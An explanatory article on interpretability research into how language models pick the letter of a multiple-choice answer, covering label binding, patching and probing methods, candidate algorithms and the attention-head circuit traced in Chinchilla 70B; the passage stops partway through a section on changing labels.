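# How language models select an answer to a multiple-choice question: the circuits and the evidence

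## What a model must do to answer a multiple-choice question

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of short pieces, called tokens, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Much of what people know about the abilities of these models comes from multiple-choice tests, because a single letter is far easier to mark than a paragraph. The model is usually given a question and a list of labeled options, and it predicts one token, the label of an option. Since 2023, several studies have looked inside models for the mechanism that produces that token. The main question they leave open is whether a model scores the options against one another or arrives at one answer first and then finds the letter beside it.

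Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, worked with questions like this one:

```
This object is white. What color is this object?
(A) white
(B) grey
(C) black
(D) brown
Answer: (
```

The open bracket at the end makes a letter the natural next token. The question requires no outside knowledge because its first sentence contains the answer, and the words "this object" (instead of a banana, for example) keep the model from relying on what it learned about bananas in training. The model must select white rather than grey, black or brown, and then produce "A", which is linked to white only because it precedes that word in this prompt. If white were elsewhere in the list, the model would still need to select it but would need to produce a different letter.

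A wrong letter can come from a failure at either job. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the colour-copying questions that Wong and colleagues adapted. All the models could write out the colour when there was no list, but some could not reliably give its letter. Size also seems to matter. In DeepMind's Chinchilla family, only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, could handle the labels.

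### The older format and the term "label binding"

Researchers tested early language models differently. They appended "white" to the question, recorded the probability the model gave to that word, then did the same separately for "grey" and each remaining option. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this cloze prompting and describes its drawbacks. A rare or clumsy wording gets a low probability even when it is the right answer, and long answers get lower probabilities than short ones. Researchers used various formulas to correct for this, and the choice of formula could change which option won. Four options require four runs of the model, or eight if the correction also needs the probability of each option without the question.

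The model doesn't see the list in any of those runs, so the comparison is left to a separate script, which picks the largest of four numbers. The listed format puts all four options in a single run, which lets the model compare them explicitly. Robinson and colleagues count this as an advantage. But the model could also ignore three of the options, and their experiments, which measured only outputs, could not distinguish the two cases. The scoring rule can't distinguish them either, because researchers take the label with the highest probability as the model's answer, however the model arrived at those probabilities.

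The listed format did not help every model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Codex (a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with further training on code) scored 83.0% with listed options and 65.6% with the best variant of the older format, while GPT-3 itself scored 41.4% and 57.4%. Robinson and colleagues attributed the difference to an ability they named "multiple choice symbol binding", or label binding for short. It means linking an option's text to its label so that the model can output the right label. The older format doesn't require this ability because it has no labels.

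One test of whether a model binds each letter to its option is to reorder the options and check whether it still chooses the same one. GPT-3 answered "A" to one question when A was pizza, and "A" again when a new order made A French beans. The researchers ran each question in every possible order and measured the share of orders in which the model picked its most frequent option text. With four options, a model that always says "A" scores 25%, since each option text comes first in a quarter of the orders. GPT-2 scored close to this minimum and Codex far above it. Training on code may help, since code often uses names to refer to values, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because a version of GPT-2 trained on code scored hardly better than GPT-2. The measure deliberately ignores whether the answer is correct, but a model that can't answer the question may still score low even if its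 binding is sound, because its choice may change with the order.

### The parts of the model

The models in these studies are nearly all decoder-only transformers. Such a model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at every token position, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. If $x_{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, then

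$$x_{\ell} = x_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer writes into it remains there for later layers to read, unless some component in between cancels it.

The attention term is itself a sum, over the layer's attention heads. A head moves information between positions. At the position that is reading, $i$, it computes a query vector $q_i$; at each position $j$ that it may read from, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key gives an attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

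$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head output} = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector, and $W_O$ is a matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. Many models also adjust the scores for position, but this doesn't affect what follows. The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the values determine what it copies. The weights sum to one, so a head that puts more weight on one position must put less on the others.

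The other term comes from the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. It can transform information already at that position but cannot bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt. Any information about the options at the final position therefore got there through attention heads, though MLPs may transform it afterwards.

At the final position the model turns the finished vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a last softmax turns these into probabilities. Since the finished vector is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, the Chinchilla study, relied on this:

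$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{r}\, W_U \sum_{c} f_c ,$$

where $f_c$ is what component $c$ (a head or an MLP) wrote at the final position, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which holds one row per vocabulary token, and $r$ is a scaling factor that depends on the size of the whole sum. With $r$ held fixed, each component has its own share in the logit of "A". Only differences between logits matter for the choice, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities as they were. A component that lifts A, B, C and D equally helps the model to answer with a letter and does nothing to pick one.

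### Tokens read only what comes before them

The sums above run over $m \le i$ and $j \le i$ because a position in a decoder-only transformer can read only from itself and earlier positions, and its vectors are not updated when later text comes in. In the worked prompt, the label "A" comes before "white", so the vectors at that label cannot hold any information about the text it labels. The end of option A comes before the other three options, so the vectors there may hold an assessment of "white" but no comparison of "white" with "grey", "black" or "brown".

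| Position | Option texts that it can hold information about |
|---|---|
| Label A | none |
| End of option A | A |
| Label B | A |
| End of option B | A and B |
| Label D | A, B and C |
| End of option D | all four |
| Final position | all four |

A model therefore cannot compare all four options until it has read the text of option D, though by the end of option B it could already have recorded which of the first two is better. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a label can also carry the information that an earlier option was correct, and they sketch how an attention head might use this. The head would ignore every label that comes after the correct text and, among the remaining labels, favour the one with the most wrong options before it, which is always the correct label. A model that has rejected the first three options can also infer that D is correct before it reads D's text.

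These limits matter because the model seems to do a good part of judging an option while reading that option, not only at the final position, which can read everything. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) provides evidence for this from reading-comprehension questions with four options. When the passage came first, 21 decoder-only models averaged 69.3%. When it came after the options, they averaged 54.5%, about what they scored with no passage. The final position could read the passage in both cases, but in the second the option texts could not, so their vectors held nothing about how well each option fitted the evidence. Models whose tokens read in both directions showed almost no gap. When Ok and Lee left the passage at the start and cut only the options' access to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is lower than when the passage came after the options, so some of the drop probably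 comes from the crudeness of the cut, but the result still supports the same conclusion.

Repeating the prompt is a simple way around the restriction, because every label and option in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. On multiple-choice tests, it helped more when the options came before the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The tests did not examine the models' activations, but the results are consistent with the masking rule.

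### Three ways of looking inside

Activation patching replaces one of the model's internal vectors during a run with the same vector from a different run. The answer to the worked prompt is A, and the answer to a second version that lists grey first and white second is B. The researcher runs the second version and stores its activations, then runs the first again but replaces one activation, such as the residual stream at the final position after layer 20, with the stored one. If the model now answers B, that activation was enough to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two uses. Patching from a run that works into one that does not shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching in the other direction shows what is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

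A positive result does not show that the decision happened where the patch was made, since the copied vector includes everything that earlier layers contributed to it. It also concerns only what differs between the two prompts. In the example the answer is white both times, so patching would miss a component that stores the colour. Negative results are weaker evidence still, because other heads sometimes compensate when a patch disrupts the usual one. When patching a single head's output, Lieberum and colleagues separate its direct effect, which is its own term in the sum of logits, from its total effect, which also includes how later components respond. Ok and Lee patched whole option texts. In prompts with the passage last, they replaced the options' vectors with those from the passage-first version and recovered 6.0 points of a 14.7-point gap, so the passage-first vectors evidently carry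 some information that the model can use.

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers. If "A" ranks first at the final position after layer 26, the label is already present in the form the model uses to output tokens. This does not show that later layers use the label, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that those layers may overwrite it. A nonsensical result from an early layer shows very little, because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, a vector can contribute to a token in directions that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. They use patching to find the layers that projection misses.

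A linear probe is a small classifier that the researcher trains on stored activations. To ask whether the newline after an option holds a verdict on that option, one collects the residual-stream vectors $r$ at many such newlines and fits weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot r + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the chosen option and near 0 for the rest, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. High accuracy on questions that the probe has not seen shows that the information is there and that a weighted sum can extract it. It does not show that the model extracts it, or uses it at all; the probe may have found a by-product of the real computation, or something that merely goes along with the right answer. The worked prompt has a trap of exactly this kind, because "white" is both the correct option and the only one whose text also appears in the question.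 Wong and colleagues saw the difficulty and trained their probes on school science questions instead.

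## Possible ways to pick an option, and what each predicts

A model given a list of options could pick a label in at least five ways. These differ in what information the model uses and where in the prompt it stores that information, so they predict different results when researchers change an option, a label or one of the model's internal vectors.

### Five algorithms

In the first, recall and match, the model works out an answer from the question alone and then looks for it in the list.

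```
answer = recall(question)
for each option i:
    match[i] = similarity(answer, text[i])
winner = option with the largest match
output label[winner]
```

In the prompt about the white object, the model would recall "white", match it to the first option text and output "A". Lieberum and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that Chinchilla does something similar, except that its query is a compressed version of the question, and some attention heads match this query to the most similar option text.

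*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on Llama-70B. Each prompt gave a list of items and asked for one kind, such as the fruit. A small set of heads in the middle layers attended from the final position to the fruit. The researchers copied these heads' queries into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list, and in 86% of cases the model ranked that fruit above every other item. Copying the queries still worked in 80% of cases when the original list had no fruit in it, so the queries evidently held a criterion rather than a particular answer. "Recall" should therefore be read broadly, since the model may bring either "white" or only a description of the right answer to the list.

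In score and softmax, the model scores each option at the end of that option's text, and an attention head at the final position reads the scores. The model doesn't need to recall anything to do this.

```
for each option i, at the end of its text:
    score[i] = evaluate(question, text[i])
weight = softmax(score)
output a mix of the labels, in proportion to weight
```

*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes attention as a "select-and-copy" operation. When all the attention weights but one are close to zero, the head copies the information at one position. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, report such heads, which they call decision heads. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and a one-dimensional feature in the option's vectors controls which option they attend to. On this account, earlier components evaluate the options, and the head only picks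 the one with the highest score.

The running winner algorithm goes through the options in order and keeps the best one so far.

```
best = first option
for each later option i, in order:
    if score[i] > score[best]:
        best = i
output label[best]
```

Wong and colleagues discuss a "winner-so-far" signal of this kind and note that the first label can't carry one, since no option precedes it. Each comparison also needs a later layer than the previous one, because a position can read only what earlier layers wrote at other positions. Four options need three successive comparisons. A model with 28 layers, such as the smaller of the two that Wong and colleagues studied, has ample room for these, but the mechanism predicts that the signal settles in later layers for later options. A simpler version would record only that a correct option has already appeared, without comparing the options.

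Counting is the scheme that Lieberum and colleagues sketch in a footnote, based on the number of wrong options before each label.

```
for each label i:
    if a correct option came before it:
        weight[i] = 0
    else:
        score[i] = k * (number of wrong options before it)
weight = softmax(score) over the remaining labels
output a mix of the labels, in proportion to weight
```

Suppose the object is black, so the third option is correct. Labels A, B and C have zero, one and two wrong options before them, and the head does not attend to D. With $k = 2$, the weights on A, B and C are about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. B comes second even though grey is no better an answer than white, because under this scheme the label just before the correct one always comes second. The head could also use the same query for every prompt, because the keys at the labels would already contain all the necessary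 information. Lieberum and colleagues consider some variant of this plausible for one Chinchilla head, L30 H45.

Finally, the model could favour a fixed label regardless of the options' content. Lieberum and colleagues found "single letter" heads that attend mostly to one letter and don't seem to respond to which option is correct. A model that did only this would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. More plausibly, the model would combine this preference with one of the other algorithms, so that each label's logit would be the sum of a signal from the options and a constant for that label. The constant would then matter mainly when the signals for the options are close. Lieberum and colleagues also note that several single letter heads together might select the correct answer even though none could alone.

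### Why comparison and retrieval overlap

In what we can call the comparison account, the relative size of several options' scores determines the choice. Score and softmax looks like a clear case of this. In the retrieval account, the model first settles on an answer and then looks up its label, and recall and match looks like a clear case.

An attention head that carries out the matching step retrieves an answer by comparing the options. The query at the final position holds the recalled answer, "white", and the keys hold the four option texts. The head computes a match score for each option and puts all four through a softmax, so the relative size of the scores determines how much it copies from each option, as the comparison account says. If "ivory" replaced "grey", the key for "ivory" would probably match "white" quite well and take some attention away from the correct option. This head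 differs from a head in the score-and-softmax account only in what its scores measure.

A model can also do both on one prompt. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question before the list, transplanting queries had almost no effect. They suspected that the model was now judging each item as it read it and leaving a flag in the item's vectors. To test this, they replaced the vectors of every item in a list with vectors from runs that asked other questions. Only one item came from a run where it was the right answer. They also copied the final-position vectors from another run. The flagged item answered neither the question in the prompt nor the question in that other run, but the model consistently chose it when they copied the final-position vectors at early or middle layers. When the question came after the list, the planted flag had little influence, as expected if the model couldn't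 judge the items while reading them.

The query mechanism was still present when the question came first. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved queries from those prompts into prompts with the question last, the queries still selected the intended item in about 40% of cases. They conclude that the two mechanisms run in parallel and that the flags usually dominate when the question comes first. Multiple-choice prompts nearly always have the question first, so flags are a plausible mechanism for them too. However, these lists required only judgements such as whether something is a fruit or an actor, and a model may not be able to flag the answer to a science question as easily.

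### Three questions about the scores

It is more useful to ask three separate questions, because a mechanism can look like comparison on one and like retrieval on another.

One difference between the possible mechanisms is where an option's score comes from. The score may measure how well the option matches a recalled answer, or it may come from an evaluation of the option itself. Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. Among the wrong options, matching would probably favour "carbon monoxide", which looks more like "carbon dioxide" than "oxygen" does. Evaluation might favour oxygen if the model knows only that plants exchange gases with the air. Sen Sharma and colleagues showed that both the query and the keys contribute to the score when the question comes after the list. After transplanting the query for "fruit", they also swapped the keys of the fruit and an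 unrelated item, and the model then chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases.

An option's score may be absolute or relative to the other options. An absolute score depends only on the question and that option's text, so it stays the same when another option changes. Since the model reads from left to right, the score at the end of option A has to be absolute, but the score at the end of option D could be relative. To check, a researcher can change A's text, keep D's fixed, and see whether D's score changes.

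Some options can only be judged with relative scores. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposes a correction to the probabilities in the older format, but acknowledges that the model still can't consider the options together, which matters for answers such as "all of the above". That option is correct only if the others are. Recall and match also works poorly for it, because the question alone wouldn't lead the model to recall those words.

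Evidence that options interact inside the model doesn't settle whether the model scores them relative to one another. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) measured how the vectors at different tokens vary together in each layer of 14 models. The middle layers compressed the prompt into a few dominant patterns, and later layers developed more structure within and between the options, which Eliasof interprets as comparison. In two of the models, replacing a wrong option with an irrelevant one reduced the ratio of between-option to within-option covariance by about 0.11. But options on the same topic may have similar vectors even if the model scores each one separately, so an off-topic replacement could lower the ratio without any comparison. Eliasof also notes that covariance is symmetric and doesn't establish causal direction.

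The remaining question is whether the scores of the rejected options affect the output. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this. A model could give each option an absolute score and then apply a softmax, so that every option's score affects the output. It could also score the options relative to one another, record which one scored highest, and not use the scores after that.

### Near-misses in a softmax and in a stored pointer

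Suppose a head at the final position gives white, grey, black and brown scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0 and −1. The share of attention that white receives is

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}+e^{0}+e^{-1}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+1.65+1+0.37} \approx 0.71 .$$

Now suppose that a better wrong answer replaces grey and gets a score of 1.8, while the other scores stay the same.

| | White | Second option | Black | Brown |
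|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Share of attention | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| New scores | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Share of attention | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

White's share falls from 0.71 to about 0.50 though its own score hasn't changed. The losing option therefore affects the output even though the scores are absolute. White still leads, so the model would probably still answer "A". The effect would be missed in an experiment that recorded only the letter, but it would be visible in the logits, because white's lead over the second option has shrunk from 0.55 to 0.09.

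This effect is easier to see when the scores are close together. If the head multiplied all the scores by five, white would start with more than 99% of the attention. Raising the second option's original score from 0.5 to 1.0 would leave white at about 99%, while raising it to 1.8 would reduce white's share to about 73%. So if a slightly better wrong option has no visible effect, that isn't good evidence against a softmax over the options. A useful test has to raise the wrong option's score until it is nearly as high as the top score.

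A model could instead store the position of the answer, a number from 1 to 4, and then look up the label at that position. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that examine models' internals, tests this hypothesis. Once the stored position is 1, the lookup returns "A" no matter how close the second option came, whether it scored 0.5 or 1.8.

This is true only after the model has set the pointer. The hypothesis in *MIB* deliberately leaves out how the model computes the position and treats that step as a lookup table with an entry for every prompt. A softmax over four scores in layer 15 could set a pointer that a head in layer 20 uses. Strengthening a losing option before layer 15 might then change the answer, while doing so after layer 20 would not. Evidence for a pointer is therefore compatible with both accounts. The pointer might also be a mixture instead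 of a single number. If the earlier head wrote 50% "first option" and 40% "second option", the losing options' scores would still affect the final logits.

### Tests that could separate the algorithms

The most direct way to test whether the losing options matter is to strengthen one of them, but changing an option's text usually changes both how plausible it is and how closely it resembles the right answer. To distinguish recall and match from score and softmax, a researcher would have to vary plausibility and resemblance separately, as in the example of the two gases.

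Removing the correct option is informative because the algorithms fall back on different things. In a softmax, the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{s_i - s_j}.$$

If the scores are absolute and the head attends only to options, removing white from the original example leaves the ratios between the other three options unchanged, and their shares become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. A counting head would instead favour the last label every time, because there would be no correct option to stop the count.

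Permuting the labels means keeping the option texts in place and giving them different letters. Wong and colleagues and *MIB* both use this to tell whether the model has stored the winning option or the letter it will output. It's less useful for telling the algorithms apart, since all of them except the fixed label predict that the model will output the new letter of the same option text.

Editing one option's score requires an intervention inside the model. Eliasof came close to this using pairs of prompts that differ in one option, with both versions the same token length. He copied the replacement option's vectors into the original run at a single layer, then measured how likely the model was to continue with each full option text. Copying them around the most compressed layer made the replacement the model's top choice in about one in ten examples. An option's vectors clearly affect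 later preferences, but copying them transfers the option's meaning along with any score, and the model might favour the replacement partly because its words are now available to copy. Eliasof also measured preference for the texts, not the labels. Wong and colleagues used narrower patches, which change a vector only along the direction that a probe has learned for correctness. Such patches would be a good test of counting, which predicts that changing the verdict on the last option should have no effect, because no later label depends on it.

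Hiding the options tests whether the model has an answer before it sees the list. If "white" is present without the list, the model can recall it, though it may still evaluate the options when they are available. Questions that need the list are more revealing. For example, no model can recall the answer to "Which of these animals is the heaviest?" before it knows which animals are in the list. A model that answers such questions well must use some method other than recall, at least for them.

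The table gives each algorithm's predictions for a model that uses only that algorithm. A real model may combine several, and its results would then fall somewhere in between.

| Algorithm | Strengthen a loser | Remove the correct option | Permute the labels | Edit one option's stored score | Hide the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and match | Takes weight from the winner if it resembles the recalled answer | Picks the option closest to the recalled answer | New letter, same option text | No effect, because the match doesn't use a stored score | The recalled answer is still there |
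| Score and softmax | Takes weight gradually and wins once its score is highest | Picks the next best; the others keep their ratios | New letter, same option text | That option gains or loses weight, and the others adjust in proportion | No answer yet |
| Running winner | No effect until it beats the leader, then a sudden switch | Picks the next best | New letter, same option text | Switches the winner if the edit changes who leads; signals at later options change too | No answer yet |
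| Counting | No effect until the model judges it correct; the earliest "correct" option then wins | Picks the last label | New letter, same option text | Changes the scores of later labels only; editing the last option does nothing | No answer yet |
| Fixed label | No effect | No effect | Same letter, or same place in the list if the preference is for a position | No effect | Same label |

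## Tracing attention heads in Chinchilla 70B

Google DeepMind published the earliest of these studies in July 2023. In it, Lieberum and colleagues traced how Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 model, gets from the text of the right option to its letter. Much stronger models have since replaced Chinchilla, but later papers still use the study's names for attention heads, and several address questions it left open.

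The approach, called circuit analysis, is to find the few components of a network that carry out a task and work out what each contributes. Researchers had mostly tried it on small models. One well-known circuit, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence, was found in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, about one six-hundredth the size of Chinchilla 70B. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so researchers had 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs to search. Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the usual methods still worked at this size, though he called the project a "many month manual slog".

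### Why the study needed the largest model

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. MMLU is hard mainly because it covers so many subjects, but the Chinchilla results suggest that the answer letters are a separate difficulty. The table shows accuracy when each prompt began with five solved examples. The researchers scored each model once on the letters and once on the option texts.

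| Chinchilla model | Scored by label | Scored by option text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%. The 7B model did somewhat better than that on the answer texts but hardly better on the letters, so it seems to have had some knowledge that it couldn't express as a letter. Because a gap of six points is weak evidence by itself, the researchers wrote a test that needs no knowledge, in which the model has to say which of four options matches a given word fragment, such as "concent". Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models had learned to answer with one of the four letters but not which one, since their average loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) was equal to $-\ln(1/4) \approx 1.39$, which is what a model gets if it gives each letter a probability of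 a quarter.

Lieberum and colleagues think the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appears only in the largest model because such questions are rare in the training data. They doubt that the task is inherently difficult for a neural network.

The study covered only the step from the right text to the right letter, and deliberately left out how Chinchilla works out which answer is right. It used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, this time without solved examples. This probably made the circuit easier to find, but the model was also probably confident on most of the prompts, so the study had fewer close cases in which a losing option might have visibly affected the output.

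### Components that write the answer

The search began at the output. Because the logits are a sum over components, the researchers could calculate what every head and MLP added to each letter's logit from a single run of the model. They then subtracted the average over the four letters:

$$d_c = \frac{1}{r}\left[(W_U f_c)_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{L \in \{A,B,C,D\}} (W_U f_c)_L\right].$$

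When A is correct, a head that adds 2 to the logit of A and nothing to the others has a net direct effect of 1.5, while a head that adds 2 to all four logits has a net direct effect of zero. The measure therefore leaves out components that only help the model answer with a letter, and the researchers found several of these.

Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had fairly large direct effects and many had small ones. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of all components, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. This calculation omits components that consistently push against the correct letter, so the 80% is not the 45 components' share of that letter's lead.

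To measure the total effect, the researchers ran the model on two unrelated questions with different correct letters, say A and C. They copied one component's output from the C run into the A run, recomputed all later layers, and recorded how the logit of C changed.

Copying the outputs of all 45 components at once made the model mostly give the letter that was correct for the other question, and recovered most of its normal loss and accuracy. Since the two questions had nothing else in common, these components must write mostly information about the letter at the final position. As with any patch, though, earlier layers may have chosen the letter.

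### Where direct and total effects disagree

For single components, direct and total effects agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, and mentioned possible artefacts, such as those from mixing activations from two prompts.

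Oddly, for prompts where B was correct, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, meaning that copying in a component from a run whose answer was B usually made B less likely. Total effects also varied widely between prompts. One head, L30 H26 (head 26 in layer 30), had a median effect of zero but a considerable effect on some prompts. The researchers had planned to use total effects to remove false positives from their list but abandoned the plan, so some of the 45 may push toward the right letter only for a later component to cancel the push.

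*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), another DeepMind study from the same month, offers a likely reason for part of this. It tested the 7B model of the Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Replacing the output of one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less. Both changes make up for the lost contribution, so the total effect of the replacement was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers in the study.

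Lieberum and colleagues worried that such backup behaviour might be an artefact of patching, with no role in normal operation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) suggest otherwise in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false, lowered the signal in one or two central neurons step by step, and measured how later units responded. Of 81 such units, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it, as they already did in the unmodified model.

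Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct letter's logit and a later component always removes 40% of whatever the head adds. The direct effect is 1.0 and the total effect is 0.6, even though no component switched on in response to the patch. If Chinchilla works this way, the total effect is the better measure of how much a head matters. Neither study examined multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B, and neither explains why the effects turned negative for B.

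### Four groups of heads

The researchers next looked at where the 32 heads attend from the final position. A head can put a lot of attention on a token and still copy almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is very short, so they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector. The heads fell into four rough groups.

| Group | What the head reads from the final position | Contribution |
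|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The label of the correct option | Raises the logit of that label |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed label, such as B | Seems not to depend on which option is correct |
| Uniform | All four labels about equally | Not worked out |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt | Probably strengthens information that is already there |

The boundaries between these types of head are not sharp. L30 H45, the head that may count wrong options, is one of a few that the study lists as miscellaneous. A commenter under Nanda's post who had worked on the project suspected that some single letter heads were undeveloped correct letter heads, but the team never looked into this. The 13 MLPs are also specialised, and most strongly raise one or two letters when those are correct but do little for the others, or even harm them. Chinchilla's good overall accuracy therefore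 comes partly from components that work only for particular letters.

Nearly all of the output heads attended to the labels. Because a label comes before its text, a head that doesn't count wrong options needs information from elsewhere about which label to read. The researchers had expected the model to copy each label forward into the text that follows it, so that the end of "(A) white" would hold both "white" and "A" and the final position could read the letter from there.

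### From the option text to the label

To find where that information comes from, Lieberum and colleagues used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves everything else alone. They changed what each earlier component contributed to the queries of the correct letter heads, then checked whether those heads attended to a different label.

The head L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent influence. It had already stood out for its large total effect and small direct effect, as expected of a head that works through other heads. L24 H18, L19 H51 and L26 H20, which the study calls content gatherers, attend from the final position to the last tokens of the correct option's text. Three more heads with strong effects, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and may clean up or amplify what the content gatherers wrote there.

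Applied to the prompt about the white object, the proposed circuit works as follows.

1. The tokens at the end of "(A) white" collect information about that option.
2. L24 H18 reads those tokens and writes to the final position.
3. The correct letter heads form their queries from the vector at the final position, which now includes what L24 H18 wrote. One of them, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect of any head.
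4. L40 H62 attends to the label "A" and copies the letter's identity, which raises the logit of "A".
5. Amplification heads may then strengthen the result.

The last step is a hypothesis, and the researchers did not verify every connection in the others.

In step 4, the value at the label must contain an "A" that the head can use. To trace how that information gets there, the researchers calculated what each correct letter head would add to the logits if it attended only to one label. They repeated this with the label's vector from successive layers. The signal for the letter's identity grew steadily with depth. Nearly all of it came from MLPs, mostly after layer 15, and the signal was the same whichever option was correct. The correct letter heads drew on different sets of these MLPs.

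The study's name for them, "symbol binding MLPs", is a little misleading. They act at the label, which comes before the option's text, so they cannot link "A" to "white". They only strengthen the information that this token is an A. The link must form later, either at the end of the option text, where the label is available, or at the final position. The study did not trace this link, but later work on positional pointers investigates it.

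### What the queries and keys contain

The most detailed part of the study concerns how a correct letter head finds its label. For each of these heads, the researchers collected the query at the final position and the keys at the four labels over 1,024 prompts. They split every vector into the average over all prompts and the deviation from that average:

$$q = q_\mu + q_\delta, \qquad k_j = k_\mu + k_{\delta,j},$$

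where $j$ stands for one of the labels. The attention score of label $j$, before scaling, then has four terms:

$$q \cdot k_j = q_\mu \cdot k_\mu \;+\; q_\delta \cdot k_\mu \;+\; q_\mu \cdot k_{\delta,j} \;+\; q_\delta \cdot k_{\delta,j}.$$

The first two terms are the same for all four labels, so they can't favour any of them. The third term can favour a label, but its query part is the same in every prompt, so it could favour the correct one only if the keys marked that label as correct, as they would if the head counted wrong options. In the fourth term, both the query and the key can vary.

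In every correct letter head, only the fourth term identified the correct label. The keys evidently don't mark the correct label in a way that a fixed query could find. The query carries the information about which option is correct, and the keys only distinguish the labels from one another. The average query seems to keep the head's attention on labels rather than other tokens. L30 H45 is not a correct letter head, so this test does not rule out counting there.

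The researchers then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the directions in which the deviations vary most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variance in the queries and keys, and the heads performed just as well when the researchers kept only these three. Four points with their average removed always fit into three dimensions, so the number three is unsurprising. The unchanged performance is more informative, as is the fact that the queries fit into the same small space.

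In L40 H62, the keys of the four labels form four tight clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. When the answer is C, the query points roughly toward the C cluster. This arrangement lets the head select any of the four labels. If the keys instead lay along a line in order from A to D, the dot product with any query would be largest at one end, so the head could never select B or C.

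The queries were more scattered than the keys, and Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the scatter reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer. In an example with invented numbers, a query pointing straight at C gives C a score of 3 and the other labels −1, the ratio in a regular tetrahedron. A query halfway between B and C then gives B and C a score of 1 each and the other labels −1.

| Query | A | B | C | D |
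|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points at C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Halfway between B and C | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Points at C, half as long | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The real clusters are less regular than this, and in every correct letter head at least two of the letters overlap considerably.

The study sums up a correct letter head in a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to this:

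```
item_number[p] = place in the list, stored at position p         (keys)
wanted         = place in the list of the correct answer         (query)
target         = the position where item_number best matches wanted
raise the logit of the token at target                           (values)
```

This version always takes the single best match. A real head computes a softmax, so when the query falls between two corners, it copies some of both letters. The researchers warn that the names are correct only to a first approximation.

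### Changing the labels and the separators

In the pseudocode, the keys encode an option's place in the list, but they could equally well encode the token itself, such as "A". Ordinary prompts can't distinguish these explanations because their first option is always A, so the researchers changed the prompt format. They took queries and keys from the changed prompts, projected them onto the three directions found with ordinary prompts, and tested whether the resulting attention still led the model to the right letter.

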